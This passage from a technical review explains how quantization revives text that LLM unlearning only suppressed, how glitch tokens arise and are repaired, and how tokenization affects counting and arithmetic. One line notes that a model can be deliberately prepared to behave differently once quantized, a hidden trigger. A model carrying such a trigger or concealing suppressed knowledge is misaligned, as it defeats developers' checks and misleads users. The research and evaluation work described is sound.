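Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with each of the two constraints, for a total of six methods. They applied these methods to two models from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, each with about 7 billion weights. One model was trained on BBC news articles. The other was trained on the Harry Potter novels and related pages from a fan website, and those pages served as its retain set.

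To test for memorised text, the team gave each model the opening of a passage from the forget set and scored the overlap between its continuation and the real one, from 0 to 100. They then quantized the models by rounding to nearest. The table gives the scores for the Harry Potter data.

| Model | Before quantization | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained on the retain set only | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
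| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL constraint (GA_KLR) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, KL constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

GA_KLR scored 13.0 before quantization, about the same at 8 bits, and 75.6 at 4 bits. Across both datasets, Zhang and colleagues report that methods with a constraint kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. Gradient ascent alone stayed at zero only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on questions about the retain set. GPTQ and AWQ did not prevent the recovery. On the news data, GA_KLR scored 33.2 with GPTQ and 33.7 with AWQ, compared with 33.8 with rounding to nearest.

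The retrained model, which never trained on the novels, is a control. Its score of 14.3 reflects how much a plausible continuation overlaps with the real text anyway. Quantization lowered this score slightly, so rounding does not by itself make a model reproduce text from Harry Potter.

The percentages depend on the baseline. Before quantization the original model scored 99.8, so GA_KLR's score of 13.0 means it kept 13 per cent. At 4 bits the original scored only 85.3, and the team compares GA_KLR's 4-bit score of 75.6 with that figure, which gives 89 per cent. Compared with 99.8, it would be 76 per cent. If we count from the control's score of 13.6 instead of from zero, the 4-bit GA_KLR model had (75.6 − 13.6)/(85.3 − 13.6), or 86 per cent, of what the quantized original had memorised.

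The choice of baseline matters more for the news data, where 4-bit rounding cut the original model's score from 58.4 to 34.2. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantization took the unlearned news models from 13 to 54 per cent of the original's knowledge. Those figures match the average score of the four constrained methods divided by 58.4. Divided by 34.2, the second figure would be 92 per cent. The quantized original is the better baseline for judging whether rounding undid the unlearning, while the raw score is a better guide to how much text a user could extract.

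Quantization also restored abilities that unlearning had damaged. It raised GA_KLR's score on questions about the Harry Potter retain set from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original model's 50.5. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen an improvement. The verbatim score of every constrained model rose, so the changes did not offset one another the way flips on a benchmark do.

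### When rounding erases a change

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the size of the quantization step. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the 4-bit step is 200/8 = 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. The 8-bit step is 200/128, or about 1.56. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, its 4-bit value stays at 0, while its 8-bit value goes from about 3.1 to 4.7. If most weights behave like this one, the original and unlearned models are nearly identical at 4 bits.

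The paper states in one place that a change must exceed the full step to register, and in another that it must exceed half a step. Neither is correct. A change of 0.2 can move a weight from 12.4 to 12.6 and its 4-bit value from 0 to 25, while a change of 24.8, from −12.4 to 12.4, has no effect. Only a change of at least a full step is certain to register. (Half a step was the right threshold in the earlier example of weight sticking because that weight started exactly on a BF16 value.)

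For a change d smaller than the step size s, what matters is the distance from the weight to the next boundary in the direction of the change. If the weights are spread evenly within the intervals, this distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to s. The weight crosses the boundary if the distance is less than d, so

probability of a new stored value = d/s.

In the example, a change of 2 registers 8 per cent of the time at 4 bits and always at 8 bits.

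Mishra and Mehreen's measurements allow a rough check of the formula. Their quantization used a single step size for the whole model, 0.0167 at 8 bits and 0.268 at 4 bits. With an average weight change of 0.00003, the formula predicts that 0.18 per cent of the weights get a new stored value at 8 bits and about 0.01 per cent at 4 bits. They measured 0.81 per cent at 8 bits and less than 0.01 per cent at 4 bits. The measured 8-bit figure is more than four times the prediction, so the assumption of an even spread is only approximate, but the formula correctly predicts that very few stored values change.

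### Whether small changes explain the whole recovery

The step-size explanation accounts for the return of both forgotten and retained knowledge, and for the difference between 8 and 4 bits. But rounding preserves small changes on average. If each weight changes by a small amount d and the step size is s, a fraction d/s of the weights cross a rounding boundary and jump by a whole step, so the average change in the stored values is (d/s) × s = d.

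Quantization replaces the many small weight changes made by unlearning with a few large ones. Each of a layer's outputs is a sum of thousands of products, so part of the changes' combined effect could survive, mixed with random error. The variance of that error is d(s − d) per weight, where d is the size of the change to the weight and s is the quantization step. It is much larger at 4 bits than at 8 because the step is 16 times as wide. At 4 bits, the error may be much larger than the effect of unlearning.

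The 8-bit results also suggest that the number of unchanged weights is not enough to predict whether unlearning will survive quantization. Mishra and Mehreen found that about 99 per cent of the stored 8-bit weights were the same in the original and unlearned models, yet unlearning survived at 8 bits in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The remaining 1 per cent seems to have been enough to suppress the text. The comparison is imperfect because practical quantizers use finer steps, which would preserve more of the changes.

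Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They treat rounding as a disturbance and argue that unlearning works only in a narrow region around the finished weights. A small disturbance ΔW changes a loss by roughly

g·ΔW + ½ ΔW·H·ΔW,

where g is the gradient and H describes how sharply the loss curves. They plotted the losses along two random directions, and the loss for the forget set curved much more sharply than the loss for the retain set. On this account, the text returns because the unlearning is fragile, whether or not the stored weights coincide with the original's.

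Both explanations could be right, since a small and finely coordinated change would be easy to erase and disturb. To separate them, one could add random noise about as large as the rounding error to the unlearned weights, without rounding them. If the text came back, this would support the fragility explanation, because noise does not give the two models the same weights.

### Repairs and their costs

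The most direct repair is to make larger changes. SURE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, raises the learning rate tenfold and updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. Combined with GA_KLR on the Harry Potter data, it lowered the 4-bit verbatim score from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the control. (In this comparison the paper lists GA_KLR's unquantized score as 23.8, not 13.0, which makes the recovery smaller but still large.)

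SURE also lowered the 4-bit score on the retain set from 51.3 to 35.5. Combined with gradient ascent and retain-set training, it reduced the unquantized model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. The team also reports that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

Wang and colleagues round a small share of the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that training takes the rounding into account, and they update only selected layers. With GA_KLR on the news data, their 4-bit model reproduced slightly more of the forget set than SURE's (22.2 against 19.3), but it kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain (38.9 against 32.5).

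Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty whenever a logit on the forget set is within 0.5 of the original model's. This doesn't necessarily push weights across quantization boundaries, although they argue that it does. Each of TinyLlama's logits is a sum of 2,048 products, so changing every weight by only 0.00025 can shift a logit by 0.5 if the inputs are about 1 in size.

Their results do not show a repair either. On the news data, the 4-bit verbatim score was 24.4 without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. The quantized original model scored 36.2. On a set of tweets, the unlearned models scored higher than the original model even before quantization, so there was no forgetting to preserve.

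*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acts on the network's internal vectors instead of its output probabilities. For text in the forget set, training turns the vector at a chosen layer away from its original direction. It updates one matrix in each of four feed-forward blocks and removes the parts of each update that would most affect how the network processes the retained text.

On the Harry Potter data, KUDA's verbatim score was 0.05 before quantization and 1.56 at 4 bits. Its score on the retain set fell from 62.0 to 48.0, about as much as 4-bit rounding lowered the original model's score, from 66.9 to 50.5. KUDA's removal of hazardous knowledge also survived quantization. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions fell from 74.2 to 28.4 per cent after unlearning and was 26.7 per cent at 4 bits, where guessing would give 25. Finding the right layers takes about two to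 three hours per model, but the training that follows takes less time than gradient ascent.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports similarly low verbatim scores for another method after 4-bit quantization, 0.87 on the Harry Potter data and 5.79 on the news data. The news score was 1.10 before quantization.

Scores this low are not necessarily better than the retrained control's 13.6, because a model never trained on the books would still reproduce some of their more predictable phrases.

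### Whether the knowledge was ever removed

Rounding to nearest uses only the model's weights, so it cannot add information about Harry Potter. The passages that the 4-bit model reproduced must therefore have been recoverable from the unlearned weights, since the control makes guessing an implausible explanation. GA_KLR had suppressed much of the text without removing it.

Quantization, a routine compression step, brought the text back without any new data or training. If a model knows only what it can produce, then the unquantized model no longer knew the text. That is a reasonable way to describe its behaviour, but it would do little to reassure a copyright holder.

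If knowledge does not return after quantization, that does not prove it was removed. Fang and colleagues point out that people can also recover suppressed knowledge by stressing keywords in a prompt or by training the model further on the retain set. When they tried keyword prompts on their own models, the models still answered fewer questions about the forget set correctly than the retrained control did, but this test, like quantization, rules out only one way of recovering the knowledge.

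Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave differently once it is quantized. Developers who claim that a model has lost some knowledge therefore need to test every version they release, including the 4-bit one.

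## Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that almost never occurred in a language model's training text, so training hardly changed their weights. When one appears in a prompt, the model can behave abnormally, for example by failing to repeat the token when asked. The division of text into tokens belongs to the algorithmic level, so running the model with more precise arithmetic would not fix the failure.

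### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program starts with a sample of text and a vocabulary of the smallest units, usually single bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, adds the combined unit to the vocabulary, and joins that pair wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Suppose the sample contains "old" four times, "gold" six times and "fold" three times, and the program never joins units from different words. The pairs o + l and l + d each occur 13 times, and the program takes the first.

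| Step | Pair joined | Occurrences | New entry | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + l | 13 | ol | ol·d, g·ol·d, f·ol·d |
| 2 | ol + d | 13 | old | old, g·old, f·old |
| 3 | g + old | 6 | gold | old, gold, f·old |

The tokenizer divides new text by applying these merge rules in the order the program learned them. "Cold" becomes c + old, and "bolt" becomes b + ol + t. The rules give every text exactly one division, called its canonical tokenization.

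After the second step, "ol" no longer occurs on its own in the sample, because a d always follows it, but it keeps its vocabulary entry. A model trained on this sample would never receive "ol" as a token during training, and might first receive it when a user asks about bolts.

### How an entry misses its training

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found leftover fragments of this kind in many vocabularies. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, has an entry for " TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building the longer entry " TheNitromeFan". The space is part of the token, since tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it. Vocabularies can also contain single-byte tokens that get no training, because UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values.

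Glitch tokens arise mainly because developers build the tokenizer separately, often from a smaller dataset than the model's. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's data can therefore be rare or absent in the model's. Land and Bartolo traced some tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, to a single document each, because its tokenizer dataset is published. One file repeated a run of mock Latin to demonstrate very long Java variable names, and by itself produced several long tokens. Another listed Wordle solutions by Swiss German dialect and produced the token "Ostschwizertütsch".

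Two models that share a tokenizer show how much it matters whether a tokenizer and its model are trained on the same data. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B trained the model and its tokenizer on the same dataset. Of the most suspicious 2 per cent of the model's tokens, about 1 per cent were severely undertrained. OLMo v1.7 7B uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and its figure was about 18 per cent. The models differ in other ways too, but this is the difference one would expect if mismatched data were the main cause of undertrained tokens.

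What happens to the numbers stored for such a token depends on which table they are in. The input embedding, the row the model looks up when it reads the token, receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the text. Otherwise it keeps its random starting values, unless weight decay shrinks it at every step:

E(v) ← (1 − ηλ) × E(v),

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an unused row would shrink to about 5 per cent of its original size in 100,000 steps.

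The token's row in the output projection changes at every step, because every logit affects the probabilities. If v is not the correct next token, plain gradient descent gives

W(v) ← W(v) − η × p(v) × h,

where p(v) is the probability the model gave to v and h is the final vector. Each such update pushes the row away from h. A token that is never correct receives only pushes of this kind, so the rows of all unused tokens drift in much the same direction. Some models use one table for both purposes, and then unused input embeddings drift as well.

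### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe coming across glitch tokens while studying how GPT models arrange their embeddings. They sorted the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary into clusters, many of which grouped related words, and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept appearing whatever the cluster was about. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, many of these strings were among the tokens closest to the average of all embeddings.

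When the two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, gave stranger answers to such requests. It replied that it had not heard, spelled out unrelated words, named a different glitch token or insulted the user. Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, although the temperature was zero.

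They then tested the whole vocabulary on davinci-instruct-beta and passed the few thousand tokens that failed to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens. About 133 were "truly weird", and the other 241 were "merely confused", mostly fragments of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", but could easily produce the fragment as part of the longer word.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that many of the strings came from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs, which were in the tokenizer's data but not in the model's more selective training text. They called this a partial explanation. They also guessed that floating-point errors caused the answers to vary at temperature zero, because a model that has not learned how to continue the text may give several tokens almost the same logit. The later findings on top-two margins make this guess more plausible.

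By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour. Searching for glitch tokens by their distance from the average embedding was unreliable, because in GPT2-xl they tended to be unusually far from that average.

### Finding undertrained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo's method uses the two effects of missing training on the embeddings. If a model has separate input and output tables, they look for input embeddings close to zero. If it has only one table, they take tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and average their output rows to get a reference vector u. They then calculate for every token

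distance(v) = 1 − W(v)·u / (|W(v)| × |u|),

which is close to 0 when the row points in the same direction as the unused ones.

Before this calculation, they set aside incomplete characters and unreachable tokens, which no text produces. To find the unreachable ones, they turn each token into text, tokenize that text and check whether the same token returns. They rank the remaining tokens and test the most suspicious 2 per cent with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token almost certain to come next. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1 per cent on all of these prompts.

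OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with how often each token occurred in it. The two were strongly correlated, and not only for the rarest tokens. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 glitch tokens, 175 of which had already been found by testing only the 2 per cent ranked highest by the indicators. Direct evidence linking a token's weights, behaviour and training frequency is hard to get when developers keep their training data private.

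Every model tested had confirmed undertrained tokens, usually between 0.1 and 1 per cent of its vocabulary. GPT-J had 200, compared with 67 in GPT-2 XL, which uses the same tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Closed models could be tested only by asking them to repeat strings. All of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed to repeat many of the candidates taken from open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o's new tokenizer had undertrained tokens of its own, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

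### Types of token and types of failure

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, searched by behaviour instead. They asked seven models to repeat tokens, spell them with hyphens and count their characters, and collected 7,895 glitch tokens from three tokenizers. Three of the researchers sorted the tokens by hand into five types. The table gives each type's share of the glitch tokens in two of the models.

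| Type | Example | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined words | ByPrimaryKey | 2.9 per cent | 20.0 per cent |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 6.3 per cent | 27.4 per cent |
| Only non-letter characters | runs of brackets and quotation marks | 47.6 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| Letters mixed with other characters | \GeneratedValue | 34.8 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Containing non-ASCII characters | réalis | 8.4 per cent | 45.6 per cent |

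GPT-4's vocabulary contains many fragments of program code, while many of the Llama entries are pieces of European languages other than English.

Li and colleagues also sorted the models' wrong answers into five groups: spelling mistakes, statements that the model could not do the task, unrelated words, repetition of the question, and random characters. Random characters were the most common wrong answer to the repetition task in all seven models, at 72 per cent for GPT-4.

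The paper is inconsistent about how the 7,895 tokens qualified for its list. In one place the criterion is failure on the repetition task, and in another it is failure on any of the three tasks. The paper's definition excludes refusals on safety grounds, yet one of its examples is GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur, a refusal with no obvious connection to a poor embedding.

### What happens inside the network

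In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of glitch tokens in a network's intermediate values. They asked Llama2-7B-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They compared these with an equal number of normal tokens, recording the attention weights and the values inside the feed-forward blocks (MLPs).

Attention weights were much more scattered for glitch tokens than for normal tokens, whose weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the weights of normal tokens mostly lay between 0 and 0.2, while those of glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1. When reduced to two dimensions, the feed-forward values of normal tokens formed a compact cloud, and those of glitch tokens spread widely around it. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave similar results.

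The team measured the gap in each layer with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values of one distribution would have to move to match the other. In Llama2, the gap was larger in later layers, especially layers 19 to 31. They interpret this as a small early disturbance that grows as it passes through the network.

That reading is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. The team sorted the tokens by whether the model repeated them, and the model prepares its answer in the later layers, so those layers would probably differ between right and wrong answers even if every token were well trained. The team's repair experiment is more informative. Moving abnormal feed-forward values towards the normal range made an average of 50 per cent of the glitch tokens in five models normal, so the abnormal values must have contributed to many of the failures.

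### Why the reported rates differ so much

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten recent models on repetition, spelling and length. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks on it. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17 per cent of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.86 per cent of that of Qwen3.8-27B.

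| A token counts as a glitch if it fails | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| repetition | 9.1 per cent | 6.8 per cent |
| repetition or spelling | 12.9 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| repetition, spelling or length | 17.2 per cent | 11.9 per cent |

The two extra tasks nearly double the Llama rate because they require information about a token's characters. Repeating a token only requires matching its input row to the output row for the same entry. To spell the token, the model must have learned its letters from other text, such as misspellings, hyphenated words or lists, because it receives only the token's number. A model can interpret a token correctly in a sentence and still miscount its characters.

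Even the repetition rate of 9.1 per cent is about 20 times the rate for the closely related Llama 3 8B in Land and Bartolo's tests, where 556 of 128,256 tokens were confirmed. Much of this difference probably arises because the studies define failure differently. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy, so a model fails if it completes a fragment into a familiar word. Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2 per cent of candidates and excluded any token to which the model gave a probability of at least 1 per cent on any prompt. The wording of the request may matter too. GlitchProber's single question, without examples, produced 6,425 failures in one Llama2 model, whereas Li and colleagues collected 7,895 from seven models with prompts that included worked examples.

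### Replacing a glitch token with other tokens

Tang and colleagues give "fortawesome" as one example. A model asked about "fort awesome", with a space, described a library of icons. When the space was removed, the tokenizer produced a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts.

Deleting the last merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves its parts separate, can repair the token but harms other words that need the same merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also builds "Infrastructure" from it. Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and the model fails a test that it used to pass. On Llama, deleting the rules for all glitch tokens repaired 36.82 per cent of them but made 9.73 per cent of the normal tokens fail. Because there are many more normal tokens, this produced about 8,100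 repairs and about 10,300 new failures, and the overall failure rate rose from 17.17 to 18.91 per cent.

After the tokenizer has finished, GlitchPatch replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes. The text, the other tokens, the merge rules and the model's weights don't change. The method relies on models' ability to read text that has been divided in an unusual way.

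A program chooses the replacements in advance. It lists the ways to cover the glitch token's bytes with normal tokens, ranks them with a quick estimate of how reliable the pieces are, and tests up to eight of them. Each must pass one basic check of repetition, spelling and length. Twelve further prompts then give it a score:

score = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8.

Here "passed" is the number of prompts the original token passed, "fixed" is the number only the replacement passes, "broken" is the number only the original passes, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. If the original passed four prompts and a two-token replacement fixes six without breaking any, the score is just under 0.5. If it also breaks one, the score falls slightly below zero. The program takes the candidate with the highest score above 0.05 and accepts it if it passes four final prompts.

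Across the ten models, this method repaired an average of 85.10 per cent of the glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent. No normal token got worse, since none was replaced. Splitting each glitch token at its last merge, without changing other words, repaired only 38 to 44 per cent in the three models tested, so it matters which pieces a token is split into.

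Shorter pieces might make spelling and counting easier regardless of what was wrong with the original token, but this can't explain the whole result, because the average repair rate was still 82 per cent among tokens that had failed repetition. In passages containing a glitch token, replacing it with the shorter pieces also reduced the models' loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8 per cent on average, which suggests that the original embedding carried less useful information.

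The practical effect on ordinary questions is small. Only 1.9 per cent of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token, and total scores hardly changed. The effect was larger on questions built around glitch tokens, which tested named entities, exact copying and code completion. Average accuracy on these in five models rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent.

### Undertraining and other causes

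The case for undertraining is strongest when a token's embedding looks untrained and the model also fails to produce the token. For OLMo, counts of how often tokens appear in the training data support this explanation directly. The longer lists based on behaviour alone probably mix undertrained tokens with tokens that fail for other reasons. Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat share a tokenizer and, according to Li and colleagues, a training dataset, yet their lists of glitch tokens overlapped by only about a third. If missing data caused nearly all the failures, the overlap would probably be much larger, even if the larger model copes better with rare tokens.

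Some of the listed tokens are also common, such as "wurden", a German verb form that Llama2-13B-chat repeated as "werden", and "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled. In the three chat and instruction datasets that Li and colleagues examined, more than 2 per cent of all tokens were on the lists. Weak knowledge of spelling, a tendency to complete fragments, or confusion between similar words would explain such cases better than a lack of training examples.

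Tang and colleagues cite online reports as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. At least two of these reports are weak evidence. The one for Claude, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes odd replies to the message "see the below" followed by a dash. Hruss attributes them to the model treating the message as unfinished and continuing it. When asked for "the math proof below", the model produced a proof and then insisted that the user had sent it. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports sending the model punctuation 649 times and discusses the same explanation for its replies to a row of spaced dashes. *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) recounts that some Reddit users suspected a leak of other people's prompts. Dashes and common English words are not rare in training text, so the fault is more likely to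 be in how the model recognises the end of a user's turn.

The reference for GPT-6 is a bug report about an "infinite token repetition loop". Models can also get stuck repeating ordinary words, so a loop alone does not indicate a glitch token. In *“are” you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that Claude Opus 4.6 repeated "are" for about 1,000 tokens. Support replied that this was a known problem that had also affected other models.

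Nonsensical output can also come from the implementational level. In February 2024, ChatGPT answered ordinary questions with meaningless strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to kernels that gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, which made the system choose the wrong token numbers. Rerunning the prompt with correct kernels would have removed that fault, whereas an undertrained token would still cause errors. A more specific check for a suspected glitch token is to compare its embedding with those of unused tokens, then give the model the same text split into different tokens.

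## How the division of text into tokens affects behaviour

Models fail on glitch tokens because those tokens lack training, but how a tokenizer divides text also affects what models do with well-trained tokens. A question with exactly the same characters can be easier or harder for a model depending on where the token boundaries fall.

### What a model receives when asked to count letters

Llama-2-7B's tokenizer divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). The model receives only the ID numbers of these four tokens, so to count the n's it must have learned how many each token contains, and it must then add 1 + 0 + 0 + 1.

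*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that this method always works, since a letter's count in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store those counts as a table. Tokenization therefore preserves the information, but the model still has to learn the table from some source.

Finding a letter's position requires more information than counting it. Working out that the first e in "northeastern" is the sixth letter requires the lengths of the tokens "n" and "ort" and the order of the letters inside "he". *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on both tasks. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77 per cent of the time, but located its first occurrence only 44 per cent of the time and its last 32 per cent. They tended to locate the first occurrence less accurately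 when the token containing it was longer (an average correlation of −0.23). Their accuracy at counting was almost unrelated to the number of tokens (−0.05), but tended to fall as the true count rose (−0.31).

More recent models still make such errors. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, to count the characters in a string. Without a reasoning step, accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent on English words that formed one token to 46.2 per cent on words of six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, so the extra tokens may not be the cause. Random strings of the same lengths as the English words used more tokens, with an average of 1.9 characters in each compared with 3.2. Across all the tasks, the models' accuracy differed significantly between random strings and English words in 25 comparisons, and was higher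 on the random strings in 23 of them. Short tokens thus seem to help, though another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

A direct test is to divide the same text into different tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?*, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to count the most common letter in tokens of 5 to 10 characters. It was right 66.5 per cent of the time with the usual tokens and 73.5 per cent when every character was a separate token. The usual grouping therefore causes some of the errors, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong with single-character tokens.

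Some of the remaining errors probably come from counting itself. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), three small models miscounted repeated list items even though the tokenizer had merged none of them. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted list items more accurately when they were random strings, which took about four times as many tokens.

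The best-known example, counting the r's in "strawberry", is now a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which leading models answered this question correctly but failed on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper argues that developers had trained models on the original question. A few screenshots can't show how common the failures were.

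### How models learn to spell

Language models learn a good deal about spelling, although their training text is already divided into tokens. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the embeddings of the early models GPT-2 and RoBERTa held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. Teaching a model the spellings made almost no difference to how fast it learned to predict text, so knowing more about spelling may do little to improve ordinary prediction.

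*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) suggests two reasons why models learn which letters their tokens contain. First, some letters go with a word's grammar or meaning, as the ending -ing does. Second, tokenizers divide related words in different ways. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, keeps "dictionary" whole but divides "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". Knowing the letters makes it easier for a model to relate the two words.

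Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tested such explanations by training small models on altered text. They then trained a classifier to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter, where guessing scores 50 per cent. With embeddings from a model trained on normal text, the classifier scored 66.7 per cent. When they replaced each token's spelling with a fixed random string, which preserved grammar but broke the link between spelling and meaning, the score fell to 53.8 per cent.

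They also replaced every letter at random, which should have left nothing to learn, but the score was still 58.2. The remaining information came from the tokenizer's merge rules. If a tokenizer usually joins t and h when they meet, a token ending in t will rarely come before one beginning with h, so a token's neighbours reveal something about its letters. The score was 62.4 with a purpose-built tokenizer and dropped to 50.1 when the researchers swapped tokens at random to remove this pattern.

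Larger models can often write out a spelling that their embeddings do not contain. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked models to spell single tokens of five or more letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94 per cent correctly and Amber-6.7B 59 per cent. A classifier could identify the first letter from LLaMA3-8B's embeddings more than 80 per cent of the time, but it did much worse on later letters. Its accuracy on those letters rose sharply a little before the middle of the network and became high only in the later layers. Some rise was inevitable, since the last layers have to represent the letter the model is about to write, so the weak result on the embeddings is better evidence that the model reconstructs most of the spelling as it goes.

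Writing a word out letter by letter also gives the model separate tokens to count. This may be why accuracy on words of six or more tokens in Larni and colleagues' tests was 75 per cent with a reasoning step and 46.2 per cent without one.

### Adding numbers grouped from the left or the right

Tokenizers also differ in how they divide numbers. Llama 2 gives each digit its own token. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 group up to three digits at a time from the left, whereas people place commas by counting from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024) illustrate this difference with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 in *Tokenization counts*.

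| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer comes from the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a group may also need a carry from the group to its right. When the digits are grouped from the left, the groups don't line up, because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added. The 3 in 315 comes from the last digits of 830 and 352 plus a carry, while the 1 and the 5 come from 208 and 945.

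Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numbers of seven to nine digits. They could send only text to these models, so they used commas to force grouping from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9.

Familiarity probably doesn't explain why commas helped, because other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well on GPT-3.5. The extra steps of computation that come with extra tokens probably don't explain it either, because separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help. The errors also fit the misalignment. When the answer was longer than both numbers, GPT-3.5 with groups from the left was right only 8.25 per cent of the time. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit has to come from a different group, like the 3 in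 315. The number of carries made no clear difference.

Zheng and colleagues later tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sums and differences of ten-digit numbers. They fed the tokens in directly, so they could change the grouping without adding commas. Accuracy rose from 36.5 per cent when digits were grouped from the left to 70.2 per cent when they were grouped from the right. This is a cleaner demonstration because the two prompts contain the same characters.

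The size of the effect in current models is harder to judge. It was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but returned in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. GPT-3.5 could overcome most of it by rewriting the problem with its digits grouped from the right before answering, and a model that reasons at length might do this unprompted. Models that give each digit its own token cannot have this misalignment.

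### Why a trailing space can change a completion

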